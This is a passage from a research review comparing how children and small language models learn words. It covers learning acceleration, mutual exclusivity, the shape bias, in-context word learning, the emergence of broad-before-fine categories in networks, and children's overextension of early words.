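The estimates are all far above 1, and the fitted distribution puts 99.5% of children above 1. Frank also fitted a version without acceleration, which did badly. To match the checklists, it had to spread the words' ages of acquisition from 5 months to 254 months (just over 21 years), whereas the accelerating version put them between 14 and 35 months.

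Including acceleration also improved predictions of data not used to fit the model. For 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists, Frank used earlier checklists to predict one from three months later. Given five earlier checklists, a model with a shared acceleration predicted better than a model with $\kappa = 1$ for 92% of the children. Giving each child a separate $\kappa$ did not improve the predictions further, and with only two earlier checklists it made them worse. The evidence that learning accelerates in general is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how quickly any particular child speeds up.

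Frank then estimated how often children had heard each word by its age of acquisition, assuming they heard about 561,000 words of speech a month. At that rate, a word that makes up one in 10,000 words would have come up about 1,000 times by 18 months, and a word that makes up one in a million would have come up about 17 times by 30 months. The words children learned later had taken fewer exposures, and this held for nouns, verbs, adjectives and function words. Some of this pattern may come from the checklist, since a rare word is unlikely to be on a list for toddlers unless they can learn it from few examples.

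### The same measure in language models

To compare language models with children, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured the models' surprisal at 609 CDI words and fitted an S-shaped curve for each word, as Chang and Bergen had done. The steepness of a word's curve gives a value in the same units as the children's $\kappa$. If a word is halfway to its lowest surprisal after 5 million words of text, then after 10 million it would be two thirds of the way there with a value of 1, and more than 99.9% of the way with a value of 10.6.

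The models' values clustered around 1. In one version of the experiment, Frank followed single models through 20 passes over the full text. A child doesn't hear the same three years of speech 20 times, so in another version he trained 180 separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million. That version showed no acceleration either.

The models' average surprisal at these words followed a power law in the number of words of training text, $D$:

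$$L(D) = E + B D^{-\beta}, \qquad E \approx 2.94,\; B \approx 312,\; \beta \approx 0.32$$

$E$ is the part of the surprisal that no amount of text would remove. Each doubling of the text removes the same share of the rest, about 20%, so the absolute gains shrink. Going from 1 million to 2 million words lowers the average surprisal by about 0.75 (in natural logarithms), and going from 12 million to 24 million lowers it by about 0.34. For children, Frank calculated a similar share from the words they did not yet say, and that share grew with age.

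### How far the two values can be compared

As with ages of acquisition, the largest difficulty in comparing children with models is that parents tick the words a child says, while surprisal measures how well a model predicts a word. Part of the rise in children's $\kappa$ may come from learning to pronounce words or from talking more. Frank acknowledges that CDI scores include changes in how much children can say overall.

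A yes-or-no measure can also rise steeply when learning is gradual. Suppose a child needs 40 useful encounters with a word, and these come at random but at a constant average rate. If 20% of such children know the word at 20 months, about 61% will know it at 24 months. That is almost the result for $\kappa = 10.6$, even though each encounter contributes the same amount. Frank's version without acceleration rules out constant learning in which the odds of saying a word grow in proportion to age, but not this kind.

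Hidaka (2013), in *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition*, tried to separate the effect of needing several encounters with a word from the effect of a learning rate that changes with age. He compared four models for each of 652 CDI words: several encounters at a constant rate, one encounter at a changing rate, a mixture of the two, and an ordinary S-shaped curve. The constant-rate model fit best for 50% of the words. The changing-rate model did relatively well for function words, which is consistent with the idea that a child has to know words like "apple" and "box" before "in" makes sense. In the mixed model, however, the number of encounters and the change in rate were almost perfectly correlated across words ($r = -0.983$), so the ages at which children learn a word provide little evidence about which of the two is at work.

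Frank applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's data, using the share of children who did not yet say each word. In two of the English datasets the typical values were 8.2 and 10.2, still far above the models' values. The formulas then match, but the children's data still count learners past a threshold, while the models' data track gradual improvement. A fairer test would train many models and count how many had reached a fixed surprisal at each point. Michaelov and colleagues found that models with different random starts follow nearly identical curves, so that count would probably jump from almost none to almost all, giving a high $\kappa$ even for models whose learning was not accelerating. The gap between about 1 and more than 10 therefore probably overstates the real difference, though it is hard to say by how much.

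Age is also a poor measure of experience, because a two-year-old has not only heard more than a one-year-old but also has an older brain. *Remembering New Words*, a review of research on infant memory, reports that the maximum time children can retain a memory increases over the first two years. They also get faster at recognising words. Any such improvement with age raises $\kappa$, whether or not it comes from knowing more words. A GPT-2 model doesn't mature in this way, because its size and learning procedure stay fixed while it trains. Hearing more speech per hour is unlikely to explain why children's learning speeds up, since Frank found that the hourly amount barely changed with age in four sets of recordings.

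Frank's evidence, as he says himself, is that a model with acceleration fits the data better than his models without it. To show that knowing words makes children better at learning words, researchers would have to teach children some words and test whether they then learn new ones more easily.

### Fast mapping and mutual exclusivity

Children can often link a new word to an object after hearing it once or twice, which psychologists call fast mapping. But they often forget the word, which limits how much fast mapping could speed up later learning. Studies cited in *Mine, Mine, Mine* found that two-year-olds remembered four fast-mapped words poorly without help, but better than chance if an adult pointed out and named the objects afterwards.

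One cue children use is mutual exclusivity, the assumption that an object has only one name. In experiments Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel published in 1988, an adult showed three-year-olds a familiar object, such as a cup, and an unfamiliar one, then asked for one of them by an invented name such as "dax". The children usually chose the unfamiliar object. When only the familiar object was there, they tended to take the new word as naming one of its parts or properties, according to *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*. A child who knows "cup" can therefore work out "dax", and the more names a child knows, the more often the assumption will help.

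Mutual exclusivity appears at roughly the right age to explain the vocabulary spurt. *Bootstrapping the early lexicon* describes an experiment in which 17-month-olds looked more at a new object when they heard a new word, while younger infants did not do so consistently. But memory is again a problem, because *Where's the Advantage?* reports that, compared with other strategies, mutual exclusivity helped children first link a word to an object but not remember the link long term.

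Ordinary neural networks tend to match new words to objects that already have names. In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, Gandhi and Lake (2019) paired 100 words with 100 objects, one to one, and trained networks on 90 of the pairs. They then tested the networks on the other ten words. A learner that had learned the one-to-one pattern would choose among the ten unused objects. Of more than 400 networks, almost all put most or all of the probability on objects that already had names. This happens because any probability a network gives to an unused object during training is taken from the right answer, so training pushes it towards zero.

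*Deep daxes* (Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda, 2020) tested whether networks tend to match a new word to a new object, which is called the mutual exclusivity bias. The networks were trained on transcripts of speech to children, with notes on which objects were present, and then had to match a new word to one of three objects, only one of which was new. Networks whose training made objects compete for each word chose the new object 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The same networks chose it 80% of the time when they instead picked the object for which a speaker would be most likely to use the word, because the familiar objects had better names. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) reports that networks that learn from speech and pictures can also show the bias, and that in most cases it was weaker in networks trained on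 two languages.

These networks all had some representation of objects, which a text-only language model lacks. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small GPT-2-type models on speech to children and gave them texts such as "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a". If each object has one name, the next word should be "cup". At every combination of model size and training length, the middle sentence instead made "ball" more probable in 85% to 100% of the tests. The effect was weaker in better models. It multiplied the probability of "ball" by about 4.4 where it was strongest, and by about 1.8 in the largest models after the longest training.

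The models had learned that parents repeat themselves. In the training text, a noun like "ball" had a 36% chance of coming up again within three sentences. But this test contains no new word, so it is closer to a test of how conversations go than to Markman and Wachtel's test. Cacioli also tried invented words, and found that the models seemed to show mutual exclusivity more often when the text mentioned no familiar object. Their answers came from the similarity between the invented words, not from ruling out the object that already had a name.

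### The shape bias

The best evidence for learning to learn comes from the shape bias. Young children who hear a new name for an object extend it to things of the same shape more than to things of the same colour or material. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) describes a 2002 experiment in which Linda Smith and colleagues taught the shape bias to 17-month-olds. In weekly play sessions over seven weeks, the children learned four invented names, such as "wif". The objects given each name had the same shape but differed in colour and material.

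The children could then pick out a new wif by its shape. This is first-order generalisation, to a new example of a known word. In a harder test, they heard an unfamiliar name for an unfamiliar object and extended it to other objects of the same shape. This is second-order generalisation, because the children had learned something about names for objects in general. Children without the training did not extend unfamiliar names in this way.

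*Beyond modeling abstractions* reports that the trained children's vocabularies also grew faster outside the laboratory than the other children's. This is causal evidence of a kind that vocabulary curves can't provide, because an experimenter changed what the children knew and their word learning sped up. A later experiment, reported in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, weakens that evidence somewhat. Infants learned to extend names according to what objects do, and applied this to new words, but their vocabularies grew no faster than a control group's. The control group already favoured shape without training, so it may have had an equally useful strategy.

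Simple neural networks can acquire a shape bias from very little training. Feinman and Lake trained small networks to name objects by shape, then tested them with objects whose shapes, colours and textures were all new. They took a network's choice to be the object that produced the most similar internal activations. An untrained network chose the object of the same shape 35% of the time. After training on three examples each of four categories, it did so 80% of the time. A network that worked from images reached 75% after six examples each of eight categories. When the names in training were based on colour, the networks acquired a colour bias instead, so the bias depended on the categories they had learned.

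Feinman and Lake also checked whether the shape bias went along with faster word learning. An earlier study had followed eight children over repeated sessions and found an average correlation of 0.75 between gains in choosing by shape and gains in count nouns. In Feinman and Lake's networks, the correlation was 0.53. A network that is improving at everything will show such a correlation even if the shape bias does not help it learn words.

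Some image networks have trouble learning shape. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) gave 24 children aged five to seven and a set of image networks the same new categories to learn from pairs of pictures. The children already had years of practice at naming things. When the pictures in a pair were easy to compare and only one pair in six came with a name, the children scored 100% on categories defined by shape and the networks scored 53%. The networks did best on size, the children's weakest feature.

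### Second-order generalisation in language models

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether predicting text can produce the same step. Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance and trained 120 small transformers, one for each combination of eight kinds of invented text, three model sizes and five random seeds. In the main kind of text, a typical sentence was "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The word "mundi" stood for a shape and was the same for every blicket, while the words for colour and texture varied. The same was true of 32 categories, so the text contained a strong pattern in which the noun determined the shape.

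Every model chose the right shape word over a wrong one 100% of the time for nouns that appeared in training, but 50% to 52% of the time for new nouns, which is no better than guessing. Neither larger models nor more text helped.

Cacioli concludes that this kind of training gives a model memorised examples without the general rule. The main test can't support that conclusion, though, because it gave the models a noun they had never seen and no example of what it named. Cacioli's own comparison with an ideal learner makes the problem plain. That learner follows a 2007 model by Charles Kemp and colleagues, which estimates a number $\alpha$ that is small when each category sticks to one shape. If a share $\beta_s$ of all categories has shape $s$, and the learner has seen one member of a new category with that shape, the probability that the next member has it too is

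$$\frac{1 + \alpha \beta_s}{1 + \alpha}$$

For the main text, the ideal learner estimated $\alpha$ at 0.005. With ten equally common shapes, this gives a 99.6% probability that a second member of a category has the same shape as the first. Before the learner has seen any member, however, the probability of each shape is $\beta_s$, or 10%. A learner that knew the rule perfectly would therefore also score 50% on new nouns.

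A follow-up test by Cacioli comes closer to the one that children passed. It put a single example before the question, such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The right shape word moved up the models' rankings, from an average position of 5.65 to 4.28. But it moved up almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a word they had just seen, without learning anything about zulls.

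This failure has an explanation that has little to do with general rules. The new nouns never occurred in training, so training had never adjusted the numbers that represent them in the model. Their activations were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.999 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Cacioli gave the new nouns representations borrowed from trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735, about the same as among trained nouns. A model that can hardly distinguish "zull" from another new word can't learn something about only one of them. Running the one-example test with nouns that the model can distinguish would settle the matter.

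The difference from Feinman and Lake's networks is also smaller than it looks. Their networks received an object's shape through the same inputs every time and were never tested with a new name, so they only had to give more weight to shape than to colour and texture. Cacioli's models had to learn from word order that "mundi" and "sallo" were the same kind of property, and then attach one of them to a new word.

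### Learning a word from context

Language models can learn new words without any change to their weights. If a text uses an unfamiliar word several times, a model can use the earlier sentences to predict the later ones. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained small models to learn a word from a few sentences. Each training example had five sentences using the same word, such as "Susie learned to ski last winter" and "People ski on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". The word was replaced with a placeholder, which was the same for every word, so the models could not store a meaning in it and had to infer the meaning from the other sentences each time.

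In the test, the models were given a sentence with one word hidden and had to match the sentence to one of four sets of example sentences. The hidden word was not among the placeholder words used in training. Random guessing would score 25%. Models trained on about 6 million tokens of speech to children scored 72%, and models trained on about 8 million tokens of more varied text scored 77%. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which had ordinary pre-training on far more text, scored 71% and 78% on the same two tests.

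So practice at learning words can give a small model, from roughly a year's worth of a child's language, the same ability that ordinary pre-training produces from far more. Wang and colleagues then gave Llama the same kind of practice, and its scores rose to 79% and 87%. They changed only the weights representing the placeholder and the mark between sentences, so Llama must already have had most of the ability before this practice.

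A model can do well on this test by matching topics, because a sentence about snow will resemble other sentences about snow whatever the hidden word means. A stricter version used unrelated sentences and tested only whether the model could distinguish new words of different classes, such as a noun and a verb, after one example of each. Llama scored 64% before the extra practice and 83% after it, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the hidden words may also have been in Llama's pre-training data, but they could not have been in the small models' data.

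In-context learning, like fast mapping, is quick but may not last. The model loses a new word once the text is no longer in its context, unless later training stores the word in its weights. Frank's $\kappa$ measures how quickly training improves a model's predictions of particular words, so it would not reflect a model getting better at picking up words from context if the model still needed as many examples as before to store one in its weights. Frank's models could provide little evidence about this, because their training data contained at most 24 million words, and in-context learning usually emerges only with far more text than a child hears.

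## Why broad distinctions are learned before fine ones

Children often learn to separate broad kinds, such as animals and vehicles, before narrower ones, such as dogs and horses. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation, and neural networks do it too. Learning curves for single words don't show it, because a child who says "dog" may still think of dogs and cats as much the same kind of thing, and a model may predict "robin" fairly well while its activations for "robin" and "salmon" are nearly identical. For very simple networks, there is an exact account of when each distinction appears.

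### Dogs, cats and bathtubs

One-year-olds can't explain what a dog is, so Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough had infants copy short scenes with toys. In one scene, an experimenter gave a toy dog a drink from a cup, then handed the infant the cup and two other toys. When the toys were another animal and a vehicle, infants almost always gave the drink to the animal. When they were a different dog and a cat, infants chose the cat as often as the dog. They seemed to understand that animals drink, without linking drinking to dogs in particular. But they preferred a dog to a bird, so their category may have been closer to "animal with legs" than to "animal".

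Mandler and McDonough (2000), in *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, used the same method to test when children learn finer distinctions. For example, an experimenter washed a toy plate in a toy sink, then let the child choose between a different sink and a bathtub. The study used four such scenes with household objects and tested eight children at each age. At 14 months, children used the right object first in 28% of the scenes and the wrong one first in 41%. The figures were 69% and 25% at 19 months, and 75% and 25% at 24 months.

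The youngest children had not simply misunderstood the game, since another group of 14-month-olds did better when the wrong object was of a more distant kind. They used the right object first in 66% of the scenes and the wrong one in 12%. Some of that gap came from an existing preference, because they had also favoured the right object before the demonstration (47% against 28%).

The results for animals are less clear. In scenes such as putting a bird in a nest, where the alternative was a rabbit, the 14-month-olds' first choices were right 50% of the time and wrong 13%. At 19 months, both figures were 50%. Mandler and McDonough still conclude that 14-month-olds did not separate the animals, and describe them putting both the bird and the rabbit in the nest. Each child had only two animal scenes, so a few choices could produce a difference like this. By 24 months, first choices were 82% right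 and 7% wrong.

Other methods have found the same general order. In one, researchers mix toys of two kinds in front of a child and record whether the child touches several of one kind in a row. According to *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy*, 18-month-olds separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses, and children could do both by 30 months. Younger and Fearing (2000), in *A Global-to-Basic Trend in Early Categorization*, showed infants pictures from two categories and found a similar shift earlier, between seven and ten months. Pauen (2002), in *The global-to-basic level shift in infants’ categorical thinking*, reports the shift in 20 infants tested at both 8 and 12 months, so it is less likely to result from comparing different children.

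### Whether infants start broad

An older view is that children first learn basic-level categories, such as dog, chair and car. "Dog", for example, is narrower than "animal" but broader than "poodle". The classic evidence came from children aged three and over, who had already had years to learn, but some evidence from infants also supports this view. Three-month-olds can tell dogs from cats after looking at pictures of one of the two species.

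Mandler and McDonough accept that finding but dispute what it means. An infant may see that dogs and cats look different without expecting them to behave differently, just as an adult can sort unfamiliar shells by pattern without knowing anything about the animals inside. On this view, infants have fine perceptual categories early, but their concepts start broad. However, a broad category also contains larger visible differences. Younger and Fearing attribute the shift they found to what infants can perceive, without assuming a separate system of concepts.

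In *Visual object categorization in infancy*, Spriet, Abassi and colleagues measured how long infants of 4, 10 and 19 months looked at each of two pictures shown side by side. They assumed that infants look for similar lengths of time at things they see as similar. At 10 months, the looking times separated animate things from inanimate ones. At 19 months, they also separated humans from other animals, and several narrower groups such as nonhuman faces and small natural objects. The four-month-olds at first seemed to look at whatever stood out most, but when the researchers made all the objects cover the same number of pixels, their looking times also separated animate from inanimate. Equalizing the objects' size therefore moved the apparent onset of the distinction up to six months earlier.

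Brain scans also complicate the idea that broad distinctions come first. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds, taken while the infants were awake and looking at pictures from 12 everyday categories. If the brain groups pictures by category, two pictures of cats should produce more similar activity than a picture of a cat and one of a tree. At two months, activity in a part of the brain that adults use to recognise objects already reflected both basic-level categories and the division into animate and inanimate things, to a similar degree. The broad division then sharpened. Its correlation with the pattern of brain activity, controlling for size, shape and colour, rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

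So the broad-first order fits infants' behavior better than it fits what their brains can distinguish. The same gap exists in models, where a probe can recover a concept that the model doesn't use. *Slow vision as a developmental feature* (Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo, 2026) suggests that one reason for the delay in infants may be that an immature brain is slow to pass on and combine visual information. The scans can't show whether two-month-olds expect anything of animals that they don't expect of chairs.

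People learn and use basic-level names such as "bird" more readily than broader names such as "animal" or narrower ones such as "robin", so naming follows yet another order. This is compatible with the work on infants, because researchers usually test naming at later ages, and adults may simply say some names more often.

### Splitting a table into distinctions

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) set out to explain why a network would learn broad distinctions first without being told which ones are broad. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The table below extends one of their examples.

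| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits any table $\Sigma$ into a sum of simpler ones, called modes:

$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha \, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T$$

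Each mode $\alpha$ is one distinction. The list $v^\alpha$ gives every item a position on it, $u^\alpha$ gives the properties that go with it, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is its strength. This table has four modes:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
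| Canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

Each entry is the sum of what the modes contribute to it. For "can move", the first mode contributes 0.5 for every item. The second adds 0.5 for the animals and subtracts 0.5 for the plants, so the entry is 1 for the canary and 0 for the oak.

The animal-plant mode is stronger than the canary-salmon mode because it accounts for more of the table. It divides all four items into two groups and involves every property except growing, whereas the canary-salmon mode separates only the canary from the salmon and involves only flying and swimming. Broad distinctions generally have larger singular values in data with a tree-like structure. Saxe and colleagues show this for items that inherit properties down a branching tree, with occasional changes along the way.

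### When each distinction appears

The network has two layers of weights, and all it does is multiply and add, which makes it linear. Training nudges the weights to reduce the squared error in the predicted properties. If $a_\alpha(t)$ is the strength of mode $\alpha$ in the network's predictions at time $t$, and $a^0_\alpha$ is its small starting value, then

$$a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau}}{e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau} - 1 + s_\alpha/a_\alpha^0}$$

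The constant $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. This is an S-shaped curve that ends at $s_\alpha$, the mode's strength in the data. Setting $a_\alpha$ to half of $s_\alpha$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the distinction:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2 s_\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{s_\alpha}{a_\alpha^0} - 1\right)$$

With a starting value of 0.001, the network has half learned what all four items share at $1.49\tau$, the difference between animals and plants at $2.15\tau$, and the difference between canary and salmon at $3.45\tau$. The network learns stronger modes earlier because the strength is in the denominator. The strength is also in the logarithm, but has much less effect there.

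The curves are S-shaped because the network has two layers. The change in each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so when both sets of weights are tiny, both change slowly. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the other's growth until little error remains to correct. The animal-plant mode takes $1.52\tau$ to reach 10% of its final strength and another $1.27\tau$ to reach 90%. If the starting value is a thousand times smaller, the mode takes $3.51\tau$ to reach 10%, but still only $1.27\tau$ more to reach 90%. The rise then looks more sudden over the whole of training, even though the data and the learning rule are the same.

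A network with a single layer of weights doesn't learn broad distinctions before fine ones. If its weights start at zero, it half learns every mode at time $0.69\tau$, regardless of the mode's strength. The order therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the strong statistics for broad categories.

Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of $K_o$ objects that tend to share $K_f$ features, hidden among $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ features. Members have each shared feature with probability $p$, and the background rate is $q$. The network learns the category only if its coherence is above 1:

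$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, so the first fraction equals 1. A category of 40 objects sharing 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, and the network learns it. A category of 30 objects sharing 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, and the network never distinguishes it from the noise, however long it trains.

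The theory also allows for basic-level categories to be learned first. If the basic-level categories within a domain are very different from one another, the distinctions between them can have larger singular values than the broad distinctions. The theory predicts that networks learn the distinctions with the largest singular values first. In a simple tree these are the broad ones, but the order can be different in other data.

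### Why a salmon can fly for a while

Children sometimes believe things that nobody could have shown them, such as that worms have bones, or that an animal with no visible legs has legs. The equation produces the same kind of error, because a learner that can tell animals from plants, but not one animal from another, will attribute the features of some animals to all of them.

The value of "salmon can fly" in the table is 0. When the network has learned everything, the first mode contributes 0.25, the animal-plant mode another 0.25, and the canary-salmon mode −0.5. These add up to 0, but the network learns the canary-salmon mode last. At $2.6\tau$, with the starting value of 0.001, the three contributions are about 0.25, 0.21 and −0.08, so the network gives "salmon can fly" a value of 0.38. It gives 0.53 for the canary and 0.04 for the oak. After that, the value for the salmon falls back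 towards 0.

The total error keeps falling even while the network wrongly predicts that salmon can fly. Learning about animals in general is the quickest way to improve the predictions overall, even though it adds some mistakes about salmon. In the single-layer network, by contrast, all the modes grow together, their contributions cancel throughout training, and the network never predicts that salmon can fly. So if a model gets worse at a fact between two checkpoints, that isn't evidence that the training data changed or that something went wrong.

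### A transformer and 92 sentences

Language models aren't linear, and they predict words rather than lists of properties. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland tested whether the account still holds for a very small transformer. They trained it on 92 three-part sentences such as "robin can fly", made from eight plants and animals, four relations such as "can" and "has", and 36 possible endings. Given the item and the relation, the model had to predict the ending. It could not be right every time because the same opening could have several correct endings. For example, a robin can fly, move and grow.

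Jones and McClelland divided the error into two parts. One part comes from endings that don't fit the relation, such as "robin has fly", and the other from choosing among endings that do. The first part fell quickly, to about 5.6 summed over the 92 sentences. The second was still about 188 at that point, and it fell slowly to about 103, the lowest possible value. For an average sentence, the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about eight equally likely endings to three.

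In the fast phase, the model relied almost entirely on the relation. After "can", it predicted things that at least some items can do, favouring common endings such as "grow" over rare ones such as "sing". In the slow phase, its predictions began to depend on the item as well. Information about the relation passes through two weight matrices, while information about the item passes through four because it has to go through the attention mechanism that carries information from earlier words. The longer route and the weaker statistics both slowed the second phase. Chang and Bergen found a similar pattern in ordinary language models, whose predictions match those based on the preceding word alone before they make much use of wider context.

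Within the slow phase, the model learned stronger modes earlier, and they rose more steeply, as the equation predicts. Its predictions first separated plants from animals, then trees from flowers, and finally the oak from the pine. One mode did not fit this hierarchy because it reflected a contrast between red and yellow across several pairs of items. It was stronger than the mode separating the oak from the pine.

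The model overgeneralised too. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, but the model's probability for "pine has leaves" rose at first, and began to fall only as the oak-pine mode started to grow. This timing links the error to the missing distinction much more closely than research with children can.

Jones and McClelland compared the similarities between the eight words in their model with those in ten large pre-trained models and found an average correlation of 0.73. This is some evidence that the small data set captures real structure. But the comparison used fully trained models, so it doesn't show that the large ones learned these distinctions in the same order.

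### From properties to the next word

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of each item's properties. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) replace the table of properties with a table of which words can follow which contexts. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 if not. From each entry they subtract the share of the vocabulary that can follow that context. If four words out of eight can follow "the organism that grows roots is", those four get 0.5 and the others get −0.5.

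The singular values of this table again determine how quickly the network learns each distinction. With small starting weights and squared error, the network learns mode $k$ at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the mode's singular value, so a distinction with half the singular value takes twice as long to learn.

Word frequency strongly predicts when models learn words. The entries record only whether a word can follow a context, not how often it does, but they can still reflect frequency through the number of contexts a word follows. In one of Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiments, two endings each followed many contexts and two others followed only one each. The model first predicted the same common ending for every context, then learned to distinguish the two common endings, and only later learned the rare ones.

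A two-layer transformer trained on sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is", followed by a suitable animal, learned to separate contexts that fit any animal from those that fit any plant by the 20th pass through the data. It learned narrower contexts, such as living in water, between the 40th and 200th passes. The transformer was trained with the usual error measure for language models, so broad distinctions also came first outside the case covered by the mathematics.

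The strongest distinctions are harder to name in more natural text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyzed tables made from children's stories and from Wikipedia, each with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and found that single modes often had no clear meaning. Combinations of the strongest five to seven modes did, but they mostly picked out grammatical groups such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. If the same is true of a large model, it may first learn broad distinctions between grammatical types of words, and only later learn to distinguish animals from plants.

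### Broad categories without common words

In real text, the effect of a category's breadth is hard to separate from the effect of how common its words are. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, avoided this problem with an invented language in which all the category words are equally common. Its four categories, M, N, P and Q, have 40 words each and appear in that order. N, P and Q each split into two halves, and a word from the first half of N can be followed only by words from the first halves of P and Q. P and Q also split into quarters, and words from each quarter of P can be followed only by words from one quarter of Q. An extra word at the beginning or end stops the model from relying on fixed positions.

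Wang and colleagues saved a small transformer every 1,000 training steps. By step 24,000, its representations of the words formed separate groups for the broad categories P and Q. The halves of each category had separated by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. In another 100 models with different random starts, the probability of the right broad category also rose first, followed by the right half and then the right quarter. The order was the same when the researchers rearranged M, N and P.

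At 15,000 steps, one model's 40 most probable endings for a test sentence were exactly the 40 Q words, although only ten were allowed. Some forbidden Q words ranked above allowed ones. None of the forbidden combinations had appeared in the training data, so the model was not repeating errors from it. As with the flying salmon, its mistakes stayed within the broad category it had already learned.

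The language gives more evidence for the broad categories than for the fine ones, even though its words are equally common. All three words before Q show that a Q word is coming, two of them show which half it will come from, and only one shows which quarter. The models were also extremely small, representing each word with four numbers, which may have made it hard to distinguish the quarters early in training.

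Children don't always move from broad to fine distinctions when learning language. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which children first learn patterns tied to particular verbs, such as who does what in sentences with "kick", and later form a general pattern across many verbs. The parallel between language models and children is therefore closer for kinds of objects than for kinds of sentences.

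### What carries over to large models

The exact equation applies only to linear networks that start with small weights. Broad distinctions can still come first in the small transformers, which have attention, more layers and the usual training error. But Jones and McClelland checked only general features of the curves, such as which modes rose first, and did not show that the equation predicts the training step at which each mode rises. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also assume that training can adjust the representation of each context freely and that each representation has at least as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary. Large models usually have far fewer, so distinctions have to share those numbers, and learning one distinction may interfere with another.

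Small starting weights matter because they give strong modes time to grow larger than weak ones. Raising the starting value from 0.001 to 0.1 shortens the time between half learning "animal or plant" and half learning "canary or salmon" from $1.30\tau$ to $0.29\tau$, and the temporary errors shrink too. Post-training starts from weights that already encode a great deal, so the equation does not directly predict the order in which an assistant learns distinctions at that stage.

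The data may be the largest obstacle. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, and in the examples above each item appears equally often. Words in ordinary text vary widely in frequency and appear in overlapping contexts. A fine distinction between two very common words, such as "he" and "she", could easily be stronger than a broad one between rare words, and a model would learn the fine one first. The categories also overlap, as the red-yellow contrast did among eight plants and animals. To predict the order in which a large model learns distinctions, researchers would have to measure how strong each one is in the training text, because a distinction's place in a human taxonomy is only a rough guide.

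## How a word's meaning is narrowed after its first use

A network that briefly predicts that salmon can fly does not yet distinguish one animal from another. Children make a similar-looking mistake with words. A child who has just learned "dog" may also use it for squirrels and wolves. Psychologists call this overextension, applying a word to more things than adults do, and it typically occurs between the ages of one and two and a half. Age of acquisition depends only on whether a child says a word, so it falls near the start of a longer process of learning what the word does not apply to.

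### Overextension in the first words

Rescorla (1980), in *Overextension in Early Language Development*, followed six children from about their first birthday until they could say roughly 75 words, at about 18 months. Their mothers kept diaries of every new word and what the child used it for. The children overextended a third of their 445 words. The true share is probably no higher, because one wrong use was enough for a word to count and Rescorla repeatedly asked the mothers about errors.

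The children overextended 76% of their vehicle words and 62% of their clothing words, but only 28% of their animal words. "Dog" was still one of 12 common words, along with "car", "ball" and "hot", that made up over a third of the overextended words.

In 55% of the overextended uses, the child applied the word to something in the same broad category, such as "truck" to a bus. Another 19% relied on a resemblance, as when a child called a centipede "comb". In 25%, the child seemed to be commenting on something connected with the object, for example by saying "doll" at the empty place in the crib where the doll usually lay. These comments may not be mistakes about meaning, since a child who could combine words might have said that the doll was gone.

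The children used many words normally before overextending them. Early in the diaries, they overextended only about 10% of the words they used, and this later rose to between 24% and 29%. Of the overextended words among each child's first 25, the children had used 63% normally for at least a month before overextending them. One boy first said "clock" for a picture of a cuckoo clock. Within a month he was saying it for watches, meters, dials, bracelets and a buzzing radio, and he eventually limited it to clocks and watches.

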